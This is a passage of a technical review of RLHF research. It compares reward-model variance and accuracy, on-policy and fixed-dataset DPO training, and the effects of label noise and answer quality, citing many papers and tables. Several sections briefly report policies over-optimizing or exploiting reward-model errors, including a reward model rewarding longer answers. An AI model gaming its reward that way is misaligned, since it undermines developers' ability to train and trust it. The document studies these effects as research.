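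The five imitations also show how a benchmark can mislead. The reward model trained only on other models' answers was right about 76% of the time on such answers, but 59% of the time on the policy's own. The one trained only on the policy's answers was right 63% of the time on other models' answers and 66% on the policy's own, and its rewards had twice the variance. A developer who relied on a benchmark of other models' answers would have chosen the first, the type that Razin and colleagues found to train policies poorly and to be prone to over-optimization. Across all six reward models, variance and accuracy combined predicted the true improvement after one pass better (a correlation of 0.94) than variance alone (0.83). Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, but that figure shouldn't be taken as typical because the researchers had deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model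 with tiny gaps between its rewards.

This account fits the contrast between best-of-n and PPO in the Tülu experiments. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for it. But Ivison and colleagues didn't report the variance of their reward models' scores, so the account is untested there. It fits Hou and colleagues' plateau less well, because they rescaled the rewards separately for each prompt, which should restore much of the lost separation between rewards.

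Besides low variance, exploitable errors in the reward model can make PPO fail where best-of-n succeeds. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well at best-of-n, but PPO exploited errors in two of them and soon made the policy worse. A reward model's accuracy can still help predict the policy's results when the test resembles the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%.

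### Partial repeats on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated all four changes on a newer model. Partial replications have all found that the dataset matters a great deal, but it is still unclear how the smaller factors rank.

Ivison and colleagues ran the later steps on Llama 3 8B. The average score rose from 61.3 after SFT to 64.1 with DPO, 64.9 with PPO, and 65.8 with PPO and a 70B reward model. The paper's text says that DPO beat PPO here, but its table shows the reverse. The larger reward model now added slightly more than the switch to PPO, and it improved truthfulness as well as reasoning. The added math and coding prompts, which did almost no harm on the older model, cut the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6.

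The 2024 puzzle reappeared in the closest repeat of the reward-model test, which the same institute ran on its newer Tülu 3 8B. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder accuracy benchmark and ran PPO with 17 reward models. The SFT model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks and the DPO version 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version, and the best did better. In best-of-16 tests of 113 reward models, by contrast, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results.

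Malik and colleagues also found that results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different fine-tuned models, even if those models shared a base model and the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. The earlier study had started both from the same fine-tuned model but hadn't tested whether this mattered. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from the practice prompts. A developer who downloads the most accurate reward model therefore may not get the best policy.

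*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found more benefit from larger reward models. With a 7B reasoning model as the policy, a 72B reward model gave about 3% higher accuracy than a 7B one on AIME 2025, a math competition, and changed coding scores by less than 1%. It also did better on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, when scores were adjusted for style. The smaller reward model tended to raise its scores by making the answers longer. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), reward models with 1.8B and 7B parameters predicted preferences about equally well, but the 7B one trained clearly better policies.

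*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared datasets with DPO held fixed, as Ivison and colleagues had, and found that a smaller, curated mixture of open datasets beat larger individual ones. It didn't vary the algorithm, so its results don't show whether the data or the algorithm matters more.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) varied the algorithm on Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B parameters, trained on GSM8K problems. At 1.5B, the best and worst of five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 on MATH, a harder test. None of 19 modified versions of DPO significantly beat the original. The ranking also changed with model size, so an experiment on one small model is a poor guide to the best algorithm for a larger one. SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, came last of the five at 1.5B with 38.7% and first of the five methods tested at 7B with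 85.8%.

Li ranks model size far above everything else, at about 50 points. The 7B model already scored 75.8% before Li trained it, so that figure doesn't measure a gain from training. The figure also depends on formatting, since the untrained 3B model scored 10.7% when answers had to follow a strict format and 62.9% when the scoring program accepted other formats.

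## Training on the model's own outputs compared with training on a fixed dataset

In the Tülu experiments, PPO outscored DPO by an average of 0.7 points when both used the same comparisons, although the two methods have the same optimum. One likely cause is that only PPO trains the policy on its own latest answers (on-policy training).

On-policy training does not require new judgments, because a reward model fitted to the old comparisons can score the new answers. Collecting fresh comparisons adds information from the judge, and Anthropic's controlled test in 2022 suggested that this helps. It is less obvious why a policy should improve by training on its own answers without new labels.

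### Why the two methods should tie

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that on-policy training adds nothing under ideal conditions. If the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions, and training always finds the best fit, then fitting a reward model and optimizing a policy for it gives the same result as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. This holds for any number of comparisons, however few answers they cover.

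More generally, the reward model learns about the judge only from the comparisons, so its scores for new answers can't contain information about the judge that the comparisons lacked, and they may contain less.

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on the 2020 summarization comparisons, using DPO for both kinds of training, with the same starting model, settings and number of updates. For the on-policy version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the on-policy version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than that of the version trained on the fixed comparisons. A round of on-policy training also improved a policy that had already been through ordinary DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the fixed comparisons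 did.

### The gap at equal KL

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of training at equal KL. They used the 2020 summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and votes from Chatbot Arena, and relabeled all the pairs with an 11B preference model in place of human judges. They trained one 770M policy directly on these pairs. They trained another on pairs of responses it generated during training, which were judged by a 770M proxy model trained on the 11B model's labels.

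Both policies used the IPO loss. The researchers tried many settings for fixed-data training but only one for on-policy training, which should have favored the fixed data. Even so, on-policy training generally had a higher win rate at a given KL divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The advantage was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Both kinds of training eventually over-optimized.

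Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations, starting with data coverage. An on-policy run covers a wider range of answers, so they saved every pair from such a run and trained a new policy on the same pairs in random order. This hardly helped, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Shuffling the pairs did harm only when it was heavy. The policy evidently benefits from training on its answers at roughly the stage when it would give them.

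Training on better answers didn't close the gap either. In one dataset, a fully trained on-policy model wrote both answers in every pair, and the 11B model labeled them. A policy trained on this dataset improved only slightly on the SFT model, although the answers it learned from were much better than its own. Fixed data worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model. This helps interpret Anthropic's result, where comparisons of better answers seemed useful. Anthropic used those comparisons to train a reward model, which then scored the policy's own answers, whereas here the policy learned from the better answers directly.

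The fixed-data policies had learned to tell better answers from worse ones, as their loss trains them to do. Their implied rewards picked the better answer in the fixed dataset 60% to 70% of the time. The on-policy ones were right slightly less than half the time but wrote better answers. Among the fixed-data policies, accuracy at this task had little to do with the win rate. Training on fixed data had made the winning answers less likely and the losing answers even less likely, which lowers the loss without making the policy write better answers.

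Tang and colleagues tested whether the loss function caused the gap by replacing IPO with plain imitation of the winning answer. The gap disappeared on the Chatbot Arena data but remained on the other datasets. They also enlarged the policy to as many as 11B parameters, and the gap narrowed only slowly as the policy grew.

These last two tests restore some support for the coverage explanation. With plain imitation, the shuffled on-policy data worked about as well as on-policy training itself. With larger policies and IPO, the shuffled data also came closer to on-policy results on two of three datasets. The case against the coverage explanation is therefore strongest for a 770M policy trained with IPO, and it may not hold for the much larger models that developers use.

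### Answers that the comparisons don't cover

In Section 6's example, DPO could move almost all of the probability to an answer that nobody had judged. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) generalizes this argument. As Swamy and colleagues summarize it, DPO needs comparisons that cover a wider range of answers than on-policy methods need, because it can't otherwise keep the policy close to the reference model.

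In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO and PPO using a small network that chose among eight answers to each of eight prompts. The preference data covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of some uncovered answers, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated uncovered answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favoring them, and PPO learned the optimal policy.

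The penalty can't fully explain the gap in language models. Swamy and colleagues applied the same penalty in both kinds of training and still found a gap. They also cite earlier experiments in which adding PPO's kind of penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it. SimPO, which has no reference model, does well on several benchmarks.

Another experiment by Swamy and colleagues supports a different version of the coverage explanation. The 2020 comparisons involve summaries from many models, so the researchers built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. A round of on-policy training from the SFT model then did about as well as ordinary DPO, because both methods learned from the SFT model's own summaries. But when the researchers started from the DPO-trained policy and sampled new summaries from it, the results improved further. This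 suggests that fixed data works well while it resembles what the policy writes and becomes less useful as the policy changes.

### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favor another explanation, that a network needs fewer comparisons to learn to judge answers than to write them. On-policy training would then have an easier search than DPO, because it searches only the policies that are optimal for some fairly simple judge, while DPO has to search all policies.

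A two-word answer shows why writing might be harder to learn than judging. Suppose the reward is 1 if the second word is good and 0 otherwise. The reference model opens with X or Y equally often, and a good second word follows X 10% of the time and Y 50% of the time. The reward model only has to recognize a good second word. But the optimal policy at beta = 1 opens with Y 61% of the time, because Y more often leads to a good second word. DPO therefore has to learn how often each opening leads to a good second word, as well as which second words are good, and in a long answer it has to learn where each word tends to lead.

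Several results fit this account. Ordinary reward models predicted unseen comparisons better than DPO policies of the same size did, as Hugging Face had also found. They were also better at choosing among many sampled summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose almost as well as large ones, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't require much capacity.

Swamy and colleagues also tried two tasks on which judging should be no easier than writing:

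- When the summaries were only two words long, on-policy training raised the win rate by about 1 point at most.
- When the reward was word overlap with a particular human summary (ROUGE-L), on-policy training gave no improvement. A judge would need to know the human summary to score an answer correctly, and anyone who knows it can simply write it out.

The first test doesn't separate the explanations well, because two-word summaries are also much easier to cover with a fixed dataset. The second is more informative, because the policy itself had written the summaries in the training pairs, as in the GPT-4o experiment, but this time another on-policy round didn't help. Still, under any explanation, on-policy training would work poorly with a reward model that fails to learn the reward.

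The account also implies that the gap should vanish with enough comparisons, since the data would eventually determine the best policy directly. In the experiments, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as the dataset grew to its full size. Swamy and colleagues think the dataset was still far too small, which is possible but leaves this prediction untested.

### When the reward model or the policy is too limited

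The proof of a tie assumes that the networks can represent what they need to learn. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when they can't. The table compares DPO on a fixed dataset with training a reward model and then optimizing the policy for it, assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect training. The measure of success is the true reward minus the KL penalty.

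| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Tie | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy can't | Reward model first does at least as well | Either can win |

When the policy network is limited but the reward model is good, optimizing for reward finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO instead fits the network to the comparisons, which may favor a different policy. When the reward model is limited but the policy network is capable, DPO avoids the reward model's errors. If both are limited in exactly the same way, the two methods again perform equally well.

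Shi and colleagues also analyzed an online version of DPO and found that it can beat both methods when the reward model and policy have the same limits. But in their analysis, online DPO receives the true judge's preferences between the policy's latest answers, so its advantage can't be credited to on-policy training alone. Even with these fresh preferences, online DPO can't always match training with a reward model when only the policy is limited.

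They checked the predictions on a 774M-parameter GPT-2. They limited the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. PPO-style training beat online DPO when the reward model was good and the policy was limited, but lost when the reward model was limited.

With a finite number of comparisons, learning a reward can be easier even if both networks are capable enough. Suppose that the judge's preferences depend on only *k* of *d* features. In a simplified problem with two-word answers, Shi and colleagues proved that the error after n comparisons shrinks roughly as

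reward model: k · log d / n

DPO: d / n

With 1,000 features, of which 50 matter, the reward model's error would be about a third as large as DPO's, ignoring constants. DPO loses the benefit of the simple reward because, as in the example with X and Y, it has to learn how the reward interacts with the reference model's tendencies. But achieving the reward model's faster rate requires searching over subsets of features, which is usually impractical. A practical alternative has a guaranteed rate no better than DPO's when n is large enough for the proven limit on DPO to apply. The experiments provide more direct evidence. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models learned the preferences better than DPO did, and their advantage was larger when there was less data.

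### Repeated rounds with and without new labels

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that helps separate the effect of on-policy data from the effect of fresh comparisons. They trained a 3B policy on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and used a 13B reward model as the true judge. Every method in the table had the same budget of about 77,000 comparisons from that judge. In GPT-4's ratings, a tie counts as half a win.

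| Training | When the judge supplied labels | True reward | GPT-4's rating against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the fixed comparisons | All in advance | 2.15 | 50% |
| DPO on sampled answers, scored by a learned reward model | All in advance | 2.25 | 53% |
| The same, in several steps | All in advance | 2.59 | 57% |
| Three rounds of DPO with fresh comparisons | 25,000 in advance, 52,000 during training | 2.67 | 65% |

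The second and third methods try to sample answers from the optimal policy for the learned reward model by rejecting low-scoring answers at random. Doing this in one step is very wasteful. If beta is 0.1 and a typical answer scores one point below the best, only about one answer in 22,000 is kept. Xiong and colleagues therefore moved toward the optimal policy gradually, starting each step from the distribution reached in the previous one. With 11 equal steps, about 40% of the answers would be kept at each step.

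Stepwise sampling gained 0.44 points of true reward over ordinary DPO without any new labels. Training with fresh comparisons gained 0.52, so the old labels were enough to get most of the improvement from repeated rounds. GPT-4's ratings gave fresh comparisons a larger lead over stepwise sampling, but they covered only 100 prompts. On a different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated the two methods about equally (60% and 59%).

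Xiong and colleagues also plotted true reward against KL divergence from the reference model. After each round of fresh comparisons, the policy earned more reward at the same KL than it had the round before. Stepwise sampling likewise earned more reward than one-step sampling at the same KL. Longer answers may account for some of the gain from fresh comparisons, because the average length rose from 161 to 263 over the three rounds. Length doesn't explain the success of stepwise sampling, whose answers averaged 240, against 241 for DPO.

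### How much of the gap repeated DPO closes

If fixed answers become less useful as the policy changes, replacing them periodically should recover much of the benefit without PPO. Xu and colleagues tested this by repeating DPO on the policy's own answers, labeled by a learned reward model. On Anthropic's assistant data, a separate reward model scored ordinary DPO at 0.611, repeated DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718, so repeating DPO closed nearly two-thirds of the gap to PPO. On a safety dataset, repeated DPO matched PPO's rate of safe answers (over 99%), but its answers were much less helpful.

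Repeated DPO did worse than SFT on programming, where test cases checked each program. On the easiest problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, a 34B Code Llama solved 38.6% after SFT, 34.2% after repeated DPO and 44.4% after PPO. This may not be a fair test of on-policy data, because Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the winner whenever the model couldn't solve a problem. PPO's lead over repeated DPO also depended on tuning, since PPO scored 18.0% before they enlarged its batches and made other adjustments.

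Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated new answers much more often in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied the number of updates before the latest version of the model wrote new answers. The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of math problems, and scores from GPT-4 as the judge on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and ArenaHard.

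| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | | |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO | 5 | | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

On AlpacaEval 2, refreshing the answers every 10 updates gave 95% of the gain from refreshing them at every update. In math, refreshing them every 100 updates was enough. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that slight shuffling does no harm. DPO matched or beat GRPO on most of these tests, so the choice between them mattered less than whether the answers were recent.

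The 30-point gap on AlpacaEval 2 probably overstates what on-policy training adds when the labels stay fixed. To score general answers, Lanchantin and colleagues used an existing reward model trained on other data. The run without refreshed data received scores only for the starting model's answers, while the other runs kept receiving scores for new ones. In math, a program checked every new answer, which amounts to adding new, reliable labels. The 10 to 12 points that Swamy and colleagues measured are a better estimate, because their reward model was trained only on the comparisons that DPO used.

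*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) still finds that repeated DPO consistently beats DPO on a fixed dataset. In the repeated version, a preference model fitted to the dataset's original pairs labeled the policy's new answers. Repeatedly generating and labeling answers takes a lot of computation, so the paper proposes DP3O, a method that aims to get the same benefit from a fixed dataset.

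## Experiments that change the quality of the labels

Training a policy on its own recent answers gets more out of a set of comparisons, but it can't correct mistakes in them. The large projects don't show how much better labels would help, because they never varied the labels alone. Smaller experiments have done so, often by spoiling good labels on purpose. They work on different parts of what people loosely call label quality:

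- random error, such as slips of attention;
- systematic bias, such as a shared habit of choosing the longer answer;
- how clearly one answer beats the other;
- how good both answers are;
- the variety of the prompts.

### The arithmetic of label error

Suppose that a careful judge would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that a slip reverses each label with probability e. A then appears as the winner if the judge chose A and made no slip, or chose B and slipped:

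observed preference = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

Subtracting one half from both sides gives a simpler form:

observed preference − 1/2 = (1 − 2e) · (p − 1/2)

Random error therefore pulls every preference toward an even split, but the better answer still wins most of the time as long as e is below 0.5. At e = 0.2, a 90% preference becomes 74%, and a 60% preference becomes 56%. At e = 0.5 the labels contain no information, and above that the worse answer wins most of the time.

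Clear preferences shrink the most when they are converted into rewards. At e = 0.2, the gap for the 90% preference shrinks from 2.2 points to about 1.05, and no gap can look larger than 1.39 points, however obvious the better answer is.

More labels can make up for random error. If a fraction e of the labels is flipped at random, the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as with error-free labeling to identify the preferred one of two closely matched answers with the same confidence.

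| Labels flipped at random | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed, relative to error-free labeling | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 | 100 |

Collecting more labels does not correct a systematic bias. Suppose the shorter of two answers is better by 1 point, but labelers unconsciously add 1.5 points for length. They will choose the longer answer 62% of the time, and even a million labels would only give a more precise estimate of that rate. On this pair the labelers behave as if e were 0.77, even if their error rate over the whole dataset is low.

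### Random flips do little harm until they are common

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured how much incorrect preference labels harm the policy. Gao, Alon and Metzler treated an 11B reward model's labels as correct, reversed between 5% and 50% of them, and trained 770M models on the resulting data with DPO. They then compared these models with the SFT model on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data.

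When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the SFT model more than half the time with 45% of its labels wrong, and fell below half only when the labels were completely random. The arithmetic predicts this kind of curve, since going from 40% to 45% error quadruples the number of labels needed. A stronger KL penalty didn't restore the win rate and sometimes lowered it further.

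Published estimates of the error rate in real preference data mostly fall between 20% and 40%, but they depend on whose judgments are treated as correct. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers 63% of the time. If every pair has a correct answer and the researchers always found it, the crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time, and Anthropic needed about 15 times as many labels as it would have with perfect ones. If both groups instead made independent mistakes equally often, each was wrong about 25% of the time, and Anthropic needed about 4 times as many labels.

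Reward models may be more sensitive to label errors than they appear. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that accuracy holds up until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If the worst-affected model scored 65% to 70% with the original labels, it fell to between 51% and 55%.

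Label errors also do harm that accuracy doesn't measure. As Shen and colleagues added errors, the reward model's predicted preferences moved closer to 50%, as expected from the formula. This means the gaps between its scores shrink, which slows PPO even when the reward model ranks the responses correctly.

### Labels that are wrong more often than right

Real labeling mistakes aren't spread evenly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for them in Anthropic's comparisons by training ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, so the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on the opposite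 label.

GPT-4's judgments on separate test pairs suggest that many of these labels were mistakes. It agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gap, 54% of those with a gap near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the most negative gap. The researchers then divided the training data into tenths by the size of the gap and trained a reward model on each:

- The lowest two tenths produced reward models that did worse than guessing. Reversing the labels made these pairs useful.
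- The next two tenths produced reward models no better than guessing.
- The rest produced good reward models, although the tenth with the largest gaps wasn't the best, apparently because the models latched onto superficial patterns.

This method picked out pairs for which e was probably above one half, whereas the doubtful labels that OpenAI tried discarding in 2020 were still right more often than not. Gao, Alon and Metzler also improved their results by keeping only clear-cut pairs, even when this removed more than half of the data, but they used the true judge's scores to choose them. This filtering didn't help when errors were equally likely on every pair.

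Correcting the labels also made PPO more stable. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained policies without a KL penalty. With the original labels, the KL divergence rose sharply and fluctuated late in training, while with corrected or softened labels it rose steadily. In GPT-4 evaluations, the policies trained with corrected or softened labels did clearly better on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and had a smaller advantage on ordinary requests. Bad labels may therefore cause some of the instability that developers control with a KL penalty.

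However, voting among reward models trained on the same labels can only find mistakes that contradict the majority. If most labelers share a bad habit, the vote will mark the careful labelers as wrong.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) changed DPO's loss to account for some pairs being more likely to be mislabeled than others. They used the formula above but gave each pair its own e, estimated from features such as the length of the answers. The model then learns nothing from a pair when e is one half, and learns the opposite of the label when e is well above that. To test the method, they flipped the labels on pairs chosen by an artificial rule based on similar features. The table shows win rates against the SFT model for a 1B Pythia model. In HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data, the chosen and rejected answers are unusually easy to tell apart.

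| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 67% | 60% | 56% | 65% | 64% |
| UltraFeedback, corrected loss | 67% | 68% | 67% | 70% | 70% |
| HH_Golden, DPO | 87% | 34% | 30% | 21% | 27% |
| HH_Golden, corrected loss | 89% | 89% | 83% | 88% | 79% |

On HH_Golden, flipping a tenth of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by 53 points, far more than random flips did in the experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler. Concentrated errors are a plausible reason, because a model can learn to recognize the affected pairs and write the bad kind of answer there. But the two experiments also used different datasets and models. On UltraFeedback, win rates didn't fall steadily as more labels were flipped, so the damage depends heavily on the data.

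This test favored the corrected loss, because the artificial errors depended on the sort of features it used to find them. With no added errors, the corrected loss changed the win rate by less than 2 points. Either the real labels had few errors that mattered or the method couldn't find them.

Identifying a universal bias requires some check outside the labels, because the formula gives the same observed preference if p is replaced by 1 − p and e by 1 − e. For example, if labelers choose the longer answer 70% of the time, careful judges might prefer it 80% of the time, with labelers wrong on one label in six, or only 20% of the time, with labelers wrong on five in six.

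### Good labels on weak answers

A label can correctly identify the better of two bad answers. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) studied this with a reward model as the true judge, so every label was correct. In their high-quality dataset, the chosen answer was the best of 16 samples from the SFT model. In their mixed dataset, half of the chosen answers were only the better of two samples.

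A 160M-parameter policy trained with DPO did worse with the mixed data than with the high-quality pairs, while one trained with PPO did about equally well with both. This is probably because only DPO trains the policy directly on the answers in the dataset. PPO was no better than DPO overall. The high-quality pairs also had a wider gap in quality between the two answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the chosen answer's quality.

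To fix this, the researchers dropped a pair whenever a reward model scored the policy's own new answer above the chosen one. With this filtering, a 1.4B policy trained on the mixed data matched ordinary DPO on the high-quality data. In a test with Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the SFT model had written three quarters of the answers. Filtering raised the policy's win rate against that model from 54% to 63%, as judged by GPT-4o.

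Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that good answers matter less than this suggests. In their simplest test, Llama 3.2 3B initially used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised the average to 81, because the model learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond either example. When both answers in each pair had three headings, DPO barely changed the average.

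They then tried to replace the expensive comparisons used to train Tülu 3 8B, in which large models wrote the answers and GPT-4o judged them. In the new pairs, a small model wrote every chosen answer and an even smaller one wrote every rejected answer, and nobody judged the individual pairs. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

| Comparisons used for DPO | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's score after training |
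|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| The same answers, judged by GPT-4o | 57.5 | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3's original comparisons | | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs performed as well as the original data. On about 20% of pairs, GPT-4o disagreed with the rule that the larger model's answer is better, yet using its labels did not raise the average score. Labels with many individual errors can evidently be good enough if they favor the better answer on average.

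Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved until the average gap between the chosen and rejected answers reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Improving the chosen answers helped little once they were about as good as Tülu's own. This roughly agrees with Morimura and colleagues' rule of dropping chosen answers that are worse than the policy's own. But two pairings of very strong models, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made Tülu worse. DPO had lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected answers, which may be harmful when even the rejected answer is better than what the policy would write.

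Geng and colleagues also proved a version of their result for a simple classifier, where training moves the student toward the better of two teachers and away from the worse. In many dimensions, the teachers' mistakes are usually nearly unrelated to the student's, so they don't cancel the useful part of the difference between the teachers. Teachers that are right 60% and 53% of the time can therefore improve a student that is right 80% of the time. The proof fails if the step from the worse teacher to the better one reinforces the student's own mistakes too strongly, so here too shared errors do the most harm.

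The evidence for the hypothesis is less clear in mathematical reasoning. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B Nemotron model on pairs of answers to math problems. Pairs from two weak models worked about as well as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, for which a program had checked which answer was correct. A wider gap in ability between the two models that produced each pair barely helped in mathematics but steadily improved science and coding scores.

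They also had one model write all the answers and tried every combination of correct and incorrect answers as the preferred and rejected ones. The starting model scored about 71.1% on math. Preferring correct to incorrect answers raised this to 73.0%, and the least effective combination, incorrect over incorrect, raised it to 71.9%. Even preferring incorrect answers to correct ones helped slightly. Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to the quality of the reasoning, which can differ even when the final answers don't. But a gain of 1 or 2 points that remains when the labels are reversed may have little to do with the labels. In the general-purpose tests by Geng and colleagues, reversing the preference removed the gain.

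The model also has to be able to use the difference between two answers. When Shen and colleagues selected pairs whose wording differed most, only their smallest reward model benefited. They also found that a larger dataset often did not improve scores on RewardBench, and that the best dataset depended on the skill tested. The choice of prompts may therefore matter, but the datasets also differed in their answers and judges, so the effect of prompt variety alone is unclear.

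### Ratings, choices and reasons for the same answers

Developers can also ask labelers for different kinds of information. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had at least three people judge most of about 7,000 pairs of answers. Each person rated both answers, chose the better one, said how much better it was, and explained why. The researchers trained 70B reward models on each kind of information and tested them on RewardBench.

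| Training information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7 |
| Written reasons followed by a verdict | 88.1 |

Ratings and choices worked about equally well when the choices also recorded how strong each preference was, and combining the two worked a little better. Written reasons did not help, but learning to write out a comparison is harder, and 7,000 pairs may be too few for it.

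The project also shows how cleaning data can inflate an agreement rate. Chance-corrected agreement among the labelers was initially 0.49. It rose to 0.84 after the researchers kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair and removed pairs on which even those differed widely, then to 0.88 after they dropped pairs with no clear winner. Removing dissenting votes raises agreement whether or not the dissenters were wrong, so the final figure is weak evidence of how careful the labelers were.

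The choice of training algorithm can also affect results much more than differences between labels. Using this one dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues started with a model that scored 56 on ArenaHard and trained policies that scored 53 with DPO, 59 with PPO and 85 with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. DPO used only the choices, while PPO and REINFORCE used a reward model that was also trained on ratings. This difference is unlikely to explain the 26-point gap between PPO and REINFORCE.

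### Human and AI labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* offers the most direct evidence on whether people make better labels than language models. It started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks, then added existing comparisons checked by either language models or people. Comparisons checked by language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, while those checked by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar examples that people had checked added 0.9.

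A second test varied how the people worked. The same annotators labeled three similar sets of comparisons:

| What the annotators had | Gain over the starting reward model |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a language model's notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a detailed procedure | 3.2 |

Unaided human judgment therefore added very little. The three sets gave results up to 0.6 points apart even before this test, so a gain of 0.4 points may be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from the notes, tools and procedure, which required annotators to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code. People made the final decision, but much of the information came from machines. The test also measured only reward models, whose benchmark scores don't reliably predict how good the resulting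 policies will be. Newer language models might check comparisons better than those of 2025 did.

Results also depend on who labels the test. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared their best reward model, trained on human labels, with an earlier Skywork model whose training data included judgments by GPT-4. On difficult questions where people had decided the right answer, the two models scored within about 2 points of each other. Where GPT-4 had decided, the Skywork model led by 11 to 19 points, so a benchmark with GPT-4's labels would have made AI labels look far better than human ones.

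Language models also tend to make different kinds of errors from people. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, GPT-4's choices were more consistent than people's. Consistent labels have less random error to average out, so fewer are needed. But they can still be biased, and a single model that labels a whole dataset repeats its bias throughout.

In the 2026 comparison by Banerjee and colleagues, AI-judged summaries beat OpenAI's human comparisons, but the summaries differed as well as the judge. The work on weak pairs kept the answers fixed, but it compared GPT-4o with a rule that prefers the larger model's answer, not with people. Together, these results show that a large gain requires labels that favor the better answer on average, but a person doesn't have to judge each pair. Even a rule as crude as the one based on model size can provide such labels.

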